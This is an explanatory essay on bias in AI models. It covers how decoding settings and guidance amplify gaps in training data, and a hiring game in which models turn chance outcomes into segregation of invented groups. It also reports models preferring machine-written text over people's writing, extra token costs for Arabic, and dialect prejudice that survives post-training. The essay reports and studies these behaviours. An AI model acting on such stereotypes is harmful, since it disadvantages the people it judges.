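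Accurate records of celebrities can give a false impression of people in general. For photographs on the film site IMDb, researchers could calculate people's ages from their dates of birth and the dates of the pictures. The women were on average 6.5 years younger than the men. Those ages are correct, and the gap probably reflects the film industry's preference for young actresses. A model trained on the pictures could learn a pattern that is true of film stars and wrongly apply it to people in other jobs.

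### Faithful to what?

A corpus can differ from the world at two points, and it helps to write them separately. Let w be the gap between two groups in the world, d the same gap in everything that people write and post, and c, as before, the gap in the corpus. Then

c − w = (c − d) + (d − w).

The first difference, c − d, comes from sampling and filtering. The data-fault account is strongest here, and Gender Shades and the dialect filters are plausible examples. The second difference, d − w, is between what people say about a group and what is true of it. Even a perfectly representative sample of human writing, where c = d, would misrepresent the world whenever d differs from w. The projection account concerns this second difference, though disowned feeling is only one possible source of it. Guilbeault and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that the shortage of women among Reddit and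 Wikipedia writers may contribute to the age gap. The film industry's casting habits are another possible explanation.

Nobody can measure d directly, because no one has a complete record of what people write. For age, researchers know that w is close to zero and that c is not, but they cannot say how much of the gap comes from filters and search engines. Even when c equals w, as in a reweighted dataset with 20 percent women engineers, w may result from unfair exclusion.

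Saying that an AI system mirrors society therefore leaves open which society and which aspect of it. The society might be the American workforce, the English-language press or the people who vote on Reddit, and the system might match how they live, what they say or what they photograph. The answer also affects how to fix the bias. If a model portrays women as younger than they are because its developers sampled badly, more representative text would help. If people write about women that way, more representative text would teach the model to reproduce their error more closely, and the correction would have to come from a source such as the census.

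## Do models copy human bias or exaggerate it?

A model amplifies a bias when the gap between two groups is larger in its output than in its training data. If c is the gap in the corpus and m the gap in the model's output, as before, then

amplification = m − c.

*BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on software that marks English learners' answers, uses the same subtraction. A positive result means the model has widened the gap, and a negative result means the model has narrowed it. In the earlier example of the fictional nurses, the gap grew from 60 points to 90, so the amplification is 30 points.

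### How 70 percent becomes 100

Pretraining alone gives little reason to expect a model to exaggerate bias, because the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the text. But the software that turns those probabilities into words can exaggerate it. Suppose a model has learned that the next word is "he" with probability 0.7 and "she" with probability 0.3. If the software always picks the likelier word, the model will write "he" every time.

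Chatbots usually draw words at random instead, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely words. If p is the learned probability of "he" and T is the temperature, the probability of writing "he" is

q = p^(1/T) / [p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)].

At a temperature of 1, q equals p. At 0.5, the exponent is 2, so q = 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84 percent. The table shows how often a model would write "he" under three output rules.

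| Learned share of "he" | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Always the likelier word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 50 | 50 | a tie |
| 55 percent | 55 | 60 | 100 |
| 70 percent | 70 | 84 | 100 |
| 90 percent | 90 | 99 | 100 |

Programs that label things normally return the most likely label, because that gives the fewest errors. Suppose women are 67 percent of the people in pictures of cooking, and a new picture gives no clue to the cook's gender. A program that always answers "woman" will be right 67 percent of the time, while one that answers "woman" at random in 67 percent of cases will be right only 56 percent. A developer who aims only for accuracy will therefore tend to get a program that exaggerates the imbalance in its data.

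In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) found that a program trained to identify activities in photographs, and who was doing them, exaggerated the gender bias in its training data. Men were the cooks in 33 percent of the training photographs of cooking, but the program identified men as the cooks in only 16 percent of new ones. The gap between women and men doubled, from 34 points to 68. Cooking was an extreme case. On average the majority gender's share rose by 5 points, and fewer than half of the 212 activities showed any exaggeration.

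Zhao and colleagues then left the trained program unchanged but constrained its final answers to keep the overall proportions close to those in the training set. This cut the average amplification by about 40 percent with almost no loss of accuracy, which is good evidence that much of the amplification arose when the program chose its answers.

Even logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical models, can exaggerate bias. When Cofone and Khern-am-nuai trained one on the COMPAS records, the racial disparity in its predictions was about 21 percent larger than in the records. A model can also exaggerate bias by learning a shortcut. *BRIDGE the Gap* suggests that marking software trained on few English learners may treat the phrasing of fluent speakers as a sign of a good answer, and so mark learners down further than its training data justify.

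### The wrong comparison

Many claims that models amplify bias are based on comparing their output with something other than their training data. For example, *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) examined 100 faces that the image generator Stable Diffusion produced for each of ten occupations. An automated classifier labelled 99 percent of the software developers as White, although only 56 percent of American software developers describe themselves that way. It labelled every flight attendant, nurse and housekeeper as female.

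These pictures are much more uniform than the American workforce, but that does not show that the model amplified its training data. If w is the gap in the world, then

m − w = (m − c) + (c − w).

Bianchi and colleagues measured the gap between the model's output and the real world (m − w), but only the gap between its output and its training data (m − c) is the model's contribution. The training pictures may already have been nearly as lopsided as the output. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection and points out that the source of the bias affects whether developers should work on the model or the data.

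One result reverses the workforce pattern instead of exaggerating it. American cooks are more likely than chefs to be White, but the generator drew most cooks as non-White and most chefs as White. Bianchi and colleagues connect this with prestige, since chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks.

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, made the missing comparison. Stable Diffusion learned from LAION, a public collection of web pictures with captions, so they could look up the training pictures for 62 occupations. They measured amplification as

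A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|,

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures. (This formula uses one group's share, so one point of A equals two points of m − c.) The average was 12.57 points, which looks like strong amplification.

But the training captions differed from the test prompts in how often they mentioned gender. People often mention gender in a caption when it is unexpected, so 68 percent of the pictures of female mechanics had captions that gave the mechanic's gender, compared with 30 percent of the pictures of male mechanics. The test prompts, such as "a photo of the face of a mechanic", never mentioned gender, so they resembled the captions that left it out, which went mostly with pictures of men. Women were 25 percent of the engineers in all the training pictures but 10 percent of those in pictures whose captions did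 not mention gender, and the generator also drew engineers as women 10 percent of the time.

Seshadri and colleagues repeated the calculation with captions that were closer to the prompts.

| Comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions that do not mention gender | 8.66 |
| Captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Captions that meet both conditions | 4.35 |
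| Training captions used as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure makes the model look better than it is, because most captions state a gender and the generator nearly always follows it. For captions that don't state a gender, the figure was 2.05. So most of the apparent amplification came from the comparison, but some remained.

This correction explains the imbalance but does not reduce it for users, because they also write short prompts that leave out gender. Much of the imbalance comes from a human habit of mentioning only the exceptions, which also spoiled the earlier attempt to find female carpenters by counting words in Wikipedia.

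### Settings that raise and lower bias

Newer experiments keep the trained model fixed and change how it produces pictures. Diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion start from random noise and remove it in steps. Roos and colleagues trained diffusion models on image collections with a known bias. In one collection, each handwritten digit appeared on its usual background colour 90 percent of the time. The model produced the usual colour less than 90 percent of the time when it used few steps, and more than 90 percent when it used many. These colours have no social meaning, so amplification need not depend on what a pattern means socially.

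The team also had Stable Diffusion draw lawyers. The share of pictures that matched the gender stereotype rose from 94.9 to 98.7 percent as the number of steps increased. The same trained model can therefore be more or less biased depending on its settings.

Another setting, the guidance scale, controls how closely a picture has to fit the prompt. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, describe its effect. If x is a picture, y the prompt and s the strength of guidance, the generator aims to produce pictures in proportion to

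p(x) × p(y | x)^s.

Here p(x) is how likely the picture is without a prompt, and p(y | x) is how well it fits the prompt. Strong guidance works much like a low temperature. Suppose that half of the people a model draws without a prompt are men, that 70 percent of engineers are men in the distribution it has learned, and that its pictures differ in no other relevant way. At a guidance strength of 1, 70 percent of the engineers it draws are men. This rises to 84 percent at a strength of 2 and 97 percent at a strength of 4.

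Guidance exaggerates the difference between a model's pictures of an occupation and the pictures it makes without a prompt, which may not be evenly split between men and women. Kim and colleagues inferred that two generators, SD3 and FLUX.2, leaned towards women when they had no prompt. As guidance increased, occupations in which fewer than about 60 percent of the pictures showed women tended to shift towards men, so an occupation that started with a small majority of women could become more male.

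In FLUX.2, stronger guidance increased the real-world majority's share in 96 percent of the tests on mostly male occupations, but in only 40 percent of those on mostly female ones. A generator that only exaggerated stereotypes would have pushed nurses towards women as reliably as it pushed engineers towards men. The difference was much smaller in SD3, at 75 and 71 percent. When the team shifted the unprompted baseline towards men, the difference shrank in both generators, which supports their explanation.

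### Caricatures of people

Language models are harder to test because most companies do not publish their training text and the public collections are enormous. *How far can bias go?* (2024) compares a model with Dolma, a public collection of three trillion tokens, but examines only a sample of 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations. Many researchers compare models with people instead.

In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), models answered survey questions as if they were people with particular characteristics. Political views explained about 10 percent of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real Americans, but 60 to 69 percent among the simulated ones. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5 percent and up to 67 percent.

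A model could produce such a caricature even if it had learned the right proportions. Suppose 60 percent of conservatives and 40 percent of liberals agree with some statement, and the two groups are the same size. Politics then explains 4 percent of the variation in their answers. If a model always gives the more likely answer for each group, every simulated conservative will agree and every simulated liberal will disagree, so politics will explain all of the variation. Simulated people's answers are also easier to predict from their politics than real people's answers are, because the model has so little other information about the people it simulates.

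Models sometimes erase differences between groups or within them. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (Wang, Brignac and colleagues, 2025) asked four models to invent profiles of individuals. GPT-4o mini described 99.8 percent of the people with men's names and all of those with women's names as liberal, although liberals are a minority of Americans. When the prompt specified a Baby Boomer, Llama 3.1 70B always made the person conservative. Both results are far from the American population, but neither shows how far the models departed from their training text.

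### Animal stories by authors, readers and models

A comparison of animal stories is unusually informative because it covers published books, ordinary people and models. Melanie Walsh, an information scientist at the University of Washington, began it with journalists at The Pudding, a data-journalism site. For *Bears Will Be Boys* (2025), they read about 300 popular children's books and recorded the gender of more than 800 animal characters. They also asked about 1,300 people to continue a story in which a talking animal, either a bear or one of six others, says it is going to the river and then gets there. The opening didn't indicate the animal's gender, and participants weren't told in the instructions that the survey was about gender.

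Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, gave nearly the same prompt to six models. They used the same seven animals, four settings (a river, a farm, a kitchen and a store) and up to three temperatures, and collected 50 stories for each combination, or 23,800 in all. They used software to work out which pronouns referred to the animal. The table gives percentages, and its last column leaves out the animals without a gender.

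| Source | Neutral or no pronoun | Male | Female | Female share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's books | 2.6 | 66.1 | 31.3 | 32 |
| People | 46.7 | 39.8 | 13.4 | 25 |
| Models, all settings | 57.2 | 40.6 | 2.2 | 5 |
| Models, river only | 65.6 | 31.6 | 2.8 | 8 |

The last row is the fairest comparison with people, who saw only the river version. The models neither copied people nor simply exaggerated their preference for "he". They made a smaller share of animals female than people did (2.8 percent, compared with about 13 percent), but also a smaller share male (31.6 percent, compared with 39.8 percent), and a larger share neutral.

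Among the animals given a gender, the result looks more like ordinary exaggeration. People chose "he" over "she" about three times to one. A temperature of 0.5 would square that ratio to nine to one, or 90 percent male, which is close to the models' 92 percent. The temperature in the experiment can't be the cause, because changing it made little difference, but training might have had a similar effect. The models' greater use of neutral wording needs a separate explanation.

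The models also differed widely. GPT-5.1 made 65.2 percent of its animals male and 33 percent neutral, while OLMo 3 made 11.5 percent male and 85.3 percent neutral. Mistral Medium wrote only nine female characters in 4,200 stories, all of them cats. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest share of female animals, at just 3.8 percent. The models probably learned from much of the same web text, so human habits alone are unlikely to explain these differences, and the developers' choices probably matter too.

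Finkley and colleagues speculate that developers use neutral language to guard against gender bias. UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) quotes Walsh calling this "our hypothesis", since most of the models are proprietary and the team could test them only from outside. Some of the results fit the hypothesis. Cats and birds lean female in children's books, and the models left these animals neutral most often. On the river prompt, the models left 88.6 percent of their cats neutral, while people left 52.7 percent of theirs neutral.

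Other details fit less well. The team chose animal stories partly because it expected that developers had *not* added safeguards for them, so a habit trained on stories about people would have had to spread to animals. That habit might be expected to produce "they", but the models used "they" for a single animal in only two of the 23,800 stories, and otherwise wrote "it" or repeated the animal's name. The models may also have copied "it" from non-fiction, much of which uses that pronoun for animals. The survey respondents are an imperfect standard too, because they were volunteers who read one website.

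Researchers could test the hypothesis on OLMo 3, because its training data and intermediate versions are public. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) compares the model at four stages, from the end of pretraining to the finished assistant, to trace its assumptions about gender and jobs. Researchers could give the bear prompt to the same four versions. If post-training produces the neutrality, the pretrained version should be neutral much less often.

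### More than a mirror?

In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji argue against the view that models merely mirror their training data, and that cleaner data would therefore solve the problem. They think cleaner data are worth having but unlikely to be enough, because models amplify biases, acquire new ones and become more biased with each generation.

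The claim that models amplify bias is partly right, but the commentary supports it poorly. It states that studies typically find larger effects in models than in the training data and the people who produced it. It cites Bianchi and colleagues, who compared pictures with labour statistics, but does not discuss Seshadri and colleagues' objection. Other studies it cites compare models with human participants, who may hide prejudices in a laboratory that they would express anonymously online. A model that copied the prejudice people express online would then seem to exaggerate human bias. Zhao, Roos, Kim and their respective colleagues provide better evidence because they knew what the training data contained or changed only how a model produces its output. But Roos's experiments also show that some settings reduce bias.

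Evidence that models acquire biases found nowhere in their training data would most weaken the view that AI bias mirrors human society. Testing for such biases requires separate experiments.

Bias can grow from one model to the next even if both only copy the bias in their training data. Suppose the gap in a corpus is 40 points. A weak model that reproduces 60 percent of it has a gap of 24 points, and a better model that reproduces 95 percent has a gap of 38, so neither exaggerates the corpus. In the animal stories, however, one newer model did exceed the human level. GPT-4o made 40.2 percent of its animals male, close to the human figure, while the newer GPT-5.1 made 65.2 percent male. But this is only one pair of models from one company, and many things changed between them.

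Marin-Llobet and colleagues also expect bias to compound, because people adopt a model's preferences and its output enters the next model's training data. Suppose human text uses "he" 70 percent of the time, a model uses it 84 percent of the time, and the model writes a tenth of the next training corpus. That corpus will then use "he" 71.4 percent of the time. The bias would grow much faster if models wrote most of the text.

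A defender of the social-reflection account can accept all of this evidence for amplification and reply that an amplifier still needs a human signal. The formula for temperature supports the reply. It can be rewritten as

log [q / (1 − q)] = (1/T) × log [p / (1 − p)].

If p is 0.5, both sides are zero at any temperature, so a model that has learned no difference between "he" and "she" will not show one. In the equation m = α + βc, amplification makes β greater than 1 but leaves α at zero. Amplification is therefore evidence against the idea that models copy bias at its original size, but not against the idea that the bias comes from people.

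However, the human bias behind a model's output can be tiny. If a corpus uses "he" 51 percent of the time, a model that always picks the likelier word will never write "she", and it would be strange to blame the writers for most of that result. Image guidance steers pictures away from what the model generates without a prompt, so if those unprompted pictures lean towards women, an occupation that is evenly split in the training pictures can drift towards men. That lean also came from human data, but it is hardly a prejudice about the occupation.

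The output rule also affects how much cleaner data helps. Suppose that developers edit a corpus until the share of "he" falls from 70 to 55 percent. At a temperature of 1, the share of "he" in the model's output will fall by the same amount. At 0.5, it will fall from 84 to 60 percent. But if the model always picks the likelier word, it will keep writing "he" every time until the developers change the rule or bring the share in the corpus below half, at which point it will write "she" every time.

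## Can a model acquire biases that no human text taught it?

If all of a model's bias comes from human writing, the model should treat groups equally when nobody has written about them. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with applicants from four imaginary villages.

### A hiring game with invented groups

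The game comes from psychology experiments by Xuechunzi Bai, a member of the team. The prompt gives a model the role of a hiring consultant in Toma City, whose residents come from the villages of Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. Each of the 40 rounds has one vacancy and one applicant from each village. The model picks an applicant, immediately learns whether the choice was a good fit, and earns a point if it was. Earlier rounds stay in the conversation, so the model can learn from them.

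The twenty jobs fall into four classes based on warmth and competence, the two scales of the stereotype content model. People associate doctors with both qualities, lawyers mainly with competence, childcare aides mainly with warmth, and janitors with neither. The prompt gives no information about the applicants except their village. It doesn't mention that every applicant has a 90 percent chance of success in every job.

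A simple rule shows how luck can turn into a stereotype. Suppose that a consultant estimates a group's chance of success in each class of job as

(successes + 1) / (hires + 2),

and always hires from the group with the highest estimate. At first every group stands at 1/2. The first doctor happens to be a Tufa and succeeds, so the estimate for Tufas rises to 2/3, and the consultant hires another Tufa. After nine successes and one failure, the estimate for Tufas is 10/12, or 83 percent. The other groups are still at 1/2, although their true chance is 90 percent, because the consultant has never tried them as doctors. If the first lawyer is an Aima who fails, the estimate for Aima lawyers drops to 1/3, and the consultant may never hire another.

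The consultant has explored too little. It stops hiring from a group it underrates, so it doesn't get the results that could correct its opinion, whereas each hire from a group it overrates tests that opinion. Underrating a group also doesn't lower the consultant's expected score in this game, since any way of choosing earns 36 points on average.

Tech Brew, a business news site, describes a study in which a model learned that one of its hires had failed as a doctor. The model then avoided hiring anyone from that person's group as a doctor and made them janitors instead. One of the study's co-authors said of such models that generalising from limited data is "literally a lot of what they're optimized for".

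### Measuring the segregation

Wu and colleagues measured how far each group ended up in its own kind of job. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares of a group's jobs that fall in each class, their entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Entropy is highest, at log₂ 4 = 2 bits, when a group's hires are spread evenly over the four classes. The stratification index is 2 minus the groups' average entropy, averaged over all runs of the game. If all of a group's hires are in one class, its entropy is 0 and the group scores 2. If they are split evenly between two classes, its entropy is −(½ log₂ ½ + ½ log₂ ½) = 1, so the group scores 1.

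| Who assigned the jobs | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Fair random assignment | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning before it answered | 0.89 |
| Leading models, average | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Random assignment scores above zero because each group gets only about ten jobs, which rarely fall evenly into four classes. A group with ten jobs split 5, 2, 2 and 1 across the classes would score 0.24. A group with 85 percent of its jobs in one class and 15 percent in another would score 1.39.

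Within each family, newer and larger models segregated more. When both answered directly, Claude Sonnet 4's segregation score was more than eight times that of the older Claude 3 Haiku. Models that did better on BBQ, a common test of social bias, tended to do worse in the hiring game. BBQ covers stereotypes that people already hold, and developers can train a model to avoid those without making it less likely to draw conclusions from too little evidence. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the trend may not have continued.

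### Did the names carry a hint?

If a model associated "Reku" with a people known for medicine, it would tend to assign Rekus to be doctors in every run. Wu and colleagues therefore compared each group's mix of jobs between runs, using an index that is 0 if the mix is always the same and 1 if it never overlaps. The models averaged 0.52 and people 0.47, so a group's jobs depended heavily on what happened in that run.

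The team then replaced the villages with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, and used jobs that Americans associate with each group. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash again segregated strongly, with stratification scores of 1.21 to 1.52. But the index of variation between runs fell to between 0.14 and 0.30, because the models gave each group much the same jobs from run to run. Learned stereotypes and luck can therefore produce similar amounts of segregation, and we can't tell from a single run which one caused it.

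The evidence is weaker for some models than for others. Claude Sonnet 4, when it answered directly, scored only 0.30 on variation between runs, as low as some of the results for real groups. The team also offered models single vacancies without any feedback, 400 times for each model and style of prompt. The stratification scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.23, and Claude's was the highest. Some models probably had slight leanings from the start, because chance would give a score of only about 0.02 for 400 hires divided about equally between the groups. The team concluded that the models had no prior associations, but it compared their scores with 0.25, the score expected from random assignment of 40 hires. Gemini 2.5 Flash gives the clearest evidence of a new bias, because it scored only 0.04 without feedback and 0.60 on variation between runs.

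The models may also have been trained on reports of the original experiments. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, found that ChatGPT-4o and Qwen copied biased behaviour described in a prompt, even when the prompt made clear that the behaviour did not reflect people's real preferences. They warn that scientific papers about bias could become self-fulfilling. Such copying could explain even the variation between runs, since Bai's human participants also formed arbitrary stereotypes.

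But imitation probably doesn't explain the whole result. The models segregated more than the people they would have been imitating. They also did so in less familiar settings, scoring 1.13 on average when they resettled refugees from four very small indigenous peoples in Canadian cities, and 1.26 when they assigned conscripts to numbered military camps.

These results call for another term in the equation that relates a model's gap, m, to the gap in its corpus, c:

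m = α + βc + ε,

where ε is the part of the gap that depends on chance in a particular run. (The differences between models trained with different random seeds are a similar effect, but they arise during training.) In the village game, c is zero and α is probably close to zero for most models, because no group does consistently worse over many runs. Only ε is large. An auditor who averaged many separate runs might find no bias at all, but the residents of Toma City would live through only one of them.

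### What reduced the segregation

Asking the models to reason before answering usually reduced the bias a little, but the reduction was often not statistically significant. Raising the temperature to 1.5 significantly reduced the bias in only one of four models. Temperature has little effect when a model strongly favours one answer. If a model gives one group a probability of 98 percent and splits the rest equally among the others, a temperature of 1.5 still leaves that group at 90 percent.

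Cutting the success rate from 90 to 10 percent helped more, presumably because frequent failures pushed the models to try other groups. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.31 when it reasoned first, but it still scored 1.23 when it answered directly. The benefit shrank with more realistic success rates. GPT-4o did well when every job had a 10 percent success rate, but when the rates ranged from 6 to 87 percent, it scored 0.82 answering directly and 0.60 reasoning first.

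Adding information about individuals also lowered the index in the refugee game, by 0.70 on average for age and education and by 0.42 for hair colour and the shape of a tattoo. A real résumé contains far more relevant information than the name of a village, so the basic game probably overstates the danger in hiring. The effect also requires feedback and memory, which a model lacks when it reads each résumé in a new conversation.

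Telling the models to be fair, or that the city valued diversity, helped less reliably than paying them for variety. The team added a bonus of

1 / (1 + n),

where n is the number of people the model had already hired from the same group for that class of job. The first Tufa in a class earned an extra point, the second half a point and the fourth a quarter. Almost all the models then segregated less than random assignment would, although Gemini remained biased. The bonus changed what the game rewarded, so it does not show that the models' impressions of the groups had become more accurate. In a version where each group really was suited to a different class of job, the same bonus reduced the number of successful hires.

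Wu and colleagues also tried a version in which the four groups had success rates of 90, 85, 80 and 75 percent in each class, with a different group best in each. Afterwards the models could name the best group only 26.3 percent of the time, barely better than guessing, and doubling the number of rounds did not help. The task was close to impossible, because even a consultant who spread the hires evenly over 40 rounds would see only two or three people from each group in each class, too few to tell a rate of 90 percent from one of 75. The team instead attributes the result to poor exploration.

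### Biases that appear in groups

Models can also develop a shared bias by interacting with each other. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) describes a naming game played by 24 copies of a model. The program repeatedly paired two copies at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten. They gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 otherwise. Each copy saw only its own last five games, and the prompt did not mention a wider group. Even so, with three of the four models tested, the group settled on one letter within about 15 rounds.

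If the models had no preference, every letter should have won equally often, but some won much more often than others. The researchers investigated this with two letters, Q and M. With nothing in memory, Llama 3.1 picked M in 50.8 percent of 10,000 first choices, which is consistent with chance. Yet groups of Llama 3.1 models favoured M so strongly that a group that began in full agreement on Q would switch to M without outside pressure.

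The difference appeared by the third game. If a copy plays M when its partner plays Q, and then plays Q when its next partner plays M, it has lost twice. It next chooses M 84.8 percent of the time. With the letters swapped, it chooses Q only 45.1 percent of the time, though an unbiased player would treat the two cases alike. Describing the individual copies as unbiased is therefore a little misleading, because each one has a bias that appears only once it has earlier games to remember.

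In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025), Barrie and Törnberg object that the models may have learned about such games from social science. They described the game to 14 models, most of which recognised it as a coordination game and knew that a player should repeat a successful choice. Ashery's team answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that contamination does not rule out genuine group dynamics, such as the collective bias. Barrie and Törnberg's objection weakens the finding that groups reach agreement, but it doesn't explain why they agree on M, because the theory of coordination games favours no letter.

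Human text might still be the source, since M is much more common than Q in English. Nobody has shown this, and it would be odd if a preference learned from text did not appear in the first choice. Choosing between letters is also quite different from social bias. Ashery and colleagues suggest replacing the letters with norms about gender and race in future work.

### A taste for machine-written prose

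Another kind of bias may disadvantage people who write without AI. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had five models choose between pairs of products, scientific papers and films. Each pair was really one item described twice, once by a person and once by a model. The table shows how often models and people preferred the option described by GPT-4.

| Item | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
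| Products | 89 percent | 36 percent |
| Scientific papers | 78 percent | 61 percent |
| Films | 70 percent | 58 percent |

The study used human raters to check whether the models simply wrote better. For products, most people preferred the human's advertisement, so the models were not copying a general human preference. The difference was smaller for papers and films, and it disappeared for films described by the older GPT-3.5. Only 13 research assistants took part, with six rating each type of item. The film test is also the least controlled, because the models wrote their summaries from only a title and a year, whereas for products they worked from a list of facts taken from the human's advertisement.

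Models might prefer their own writing, or model-written text in general. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed Laurito's results and found that a model chose its own text only about 2 percentage points more often than expected from the text's general appeal and the model's general preference for machine prose. That difference was not statistically significant, and the analysis would almost certainly have detected a difference of 5 points. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77 and 95 percent of the time. Żatuchin has a commercial interest in the question because he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but the data he used are public.

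The cause is still unknown. Żatuchin cites research in which models gave higher marks to text they found easy to predict, whoever wrote it. Models tend to produce predictable text, so this could explain why they share a preference for machine text even if none recognises its own work. Laurito and colleagues suggest that part of the effect may be ordinary social bias, because machine prose lacks the signs of class, race or nationality that people leave in their writing. If so, some of the apparent prejudice against humans would be prejudice against particular groups of humans. Either way, people might have to pay for a good model to rewrite their applications or advertisements, which the team calls a "gate tax", and those who can't afford it could lose out.

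### What Arabic costs

Some inequality exists before a model has learned anything, because its encoding splits the same text into more tokens in some languages than in others. Boisnard measured this with ten sentences translated into several languages. The table shows each language's average token count relative to English.

| Model | Standard Arabic | Moroccan Arabic, Arabic script | Moroccan Arabic, Latin script | French |
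|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.62 | 1.59 | 1.86 | 1.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.07 | 1.85 | 1.51 | 1.31 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.94 | 3.46 | 1.96 | 1.48 |

If a company charges by the token, prices rise by the same ratios. A text that costs $2 to process in English would cost $3.24 in standard Arabic at GPT-4.1's ratio and $7.88 at Mistral's. A model's working space also holds less text, so a space that fits 100 pages of English would fit the equivalent of about 62 pages in Arabic at GPT-4.1's ratio and 25 at Mistral's. The amount of computation can rise faster than the number of tokens, because a model compares tokens with each other. Boisnard cites an estimate that doubling the number of tokens can multiply the cost of training by up to four.

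Ten short sentences are too few for precise ratios. Claude's count for English was also about twice the other systems', which suggests that it included some fixed formatting tokens. If so, the true ratio for Arabic is higher than 2.07. But the difference between English and Arabic is large in every system, and it disadvantages Arabic speakers even if the model never writes anything negative about them.

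### Content, process and engineering

People made the same mistake as the models in the hiring game, which a defender of the social-reflection account could cite in its support. But people and models share a way of learning that doesn't require any human text. The consultant who follows the simple formula would segregate the city without having read anything. Human writing might have taught the models to generalise so quickly, but so might training on puzzles in which a few examples are enough. Wu's experiments do not distinguish between these possibilities.

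The human results are also hard for the projection account to explain. Bai's participants had no history with Tufas or Wekis, and so no obvious fear or envy to project onto them, yet they came to rate some villages as more competent or caring than others. Projection may still help to explain why prejudice against real groups is so bitter, but people can form a stereotype without it.

The dominance of English on the web explains why Arabic speakers pay more, but not how much more. OpenAI and Mistral built their systems in the same unequal society, yet one encoding needs 1.62 times as many tokens for standard Arabic as for English, while the other needs 3.94 times as many. Mistral's encoding also uses far fewer tokens for Moroccan Arabic in Latin letters than in Arabic script, although the meaning is the same. A different vocabulary could therefore remove much of the extra cost without any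 change in society.

Researchers can distinguish these sources of bias by changing one thing at a time.

| Source of the bias | Test | Result if this is the source |
|---|---|---|
| Human content | Swap the names of the groups | The bias follows the name |
| A learning process that people share | Rerun the task with different early luck | A different group suffers |
| Engineering | Change the encoding or settings but keep the training text | The size of the bias changes |

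Wu's models mostly fit the second row when the groups were invented and the first row when the groups were real. Ashery's result is harder to place because the bias followed the letter M from run to run, as a bias learned from text would, but appeared only after the models had played against each other. No one has run any of these tests on Laurito's result.

Messina's claim that bias does not originate in machines is therefore too strong. A model can produce a new stereotype from a few chance results, although people still choose its goal and what it stores in memory. Nobody knows how often this happens outside experiments. To find out, auditors would have to follow a system through a long series of decisions, because a test that presents each résumé in a fresh conversation removes the memory the bias depends on.

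## What happens to bias when developers train a model to behave well?

In post-training, the model learns the judgements of a second, much smaller group of people. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, this group was the forty or so contractors mentioned earlier. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022 that the contractors agreed with each other on about 73 percent of comparisons, so even this small group didn't share one set of values.

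The second model that learns from such ratings is called a reward model, and it gives each answer a score, r. Developers adjust the scores until they predict which of two answers a rater will prefer:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

An answer with a lead of two points should win 88 percent of the time. The developers then train the language model to earn high scores without moving too far from its pretrained habits. In the ideal solution,

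new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(r/λ),

where a larger λ holds the model closer to those habits.

Suppose a pretrained model finishes a sentence about some group with an insult 30 percent of the time and harmlessly otherwise. If the insult scores three points lower and λ is 1, the trained model will write it only 2 percent of the time. But suppose the same prejudice also leads the model to suggest a low salary for a member of the group 30 percent of the time, and raters see nothing wrong with either salary. Both salaries then get the same score, so the trained model still suggests the low one 30 percent of the time. In real training, the effects can spread from one kind of prompt to another, and the formula does not show how far.

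Developers can also use written principles. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles, and a model also judges which of two answers fits the list better. A few people write the list, but the model learns what a word like "harmful" means largely from pretraining, so the wider public's usage still affects how it applies the principles. Developers also train models to refuse some requests. A refusal prevents an insult, but an auditor can't learn from it whether the model still has the association behind the insult.

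### Prejudice against a dialect

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) gave the first strong demonstration that a hidden prejudice can survive this training. The researchers showed models pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard American English, and asked what the writer was like, without mentioning race. GPT-4 favoured adjectives such as "aggressive" and "ignorant" for writers of African American English, but "passionate" and "intelligent" when a prompt explicitly named Black people.

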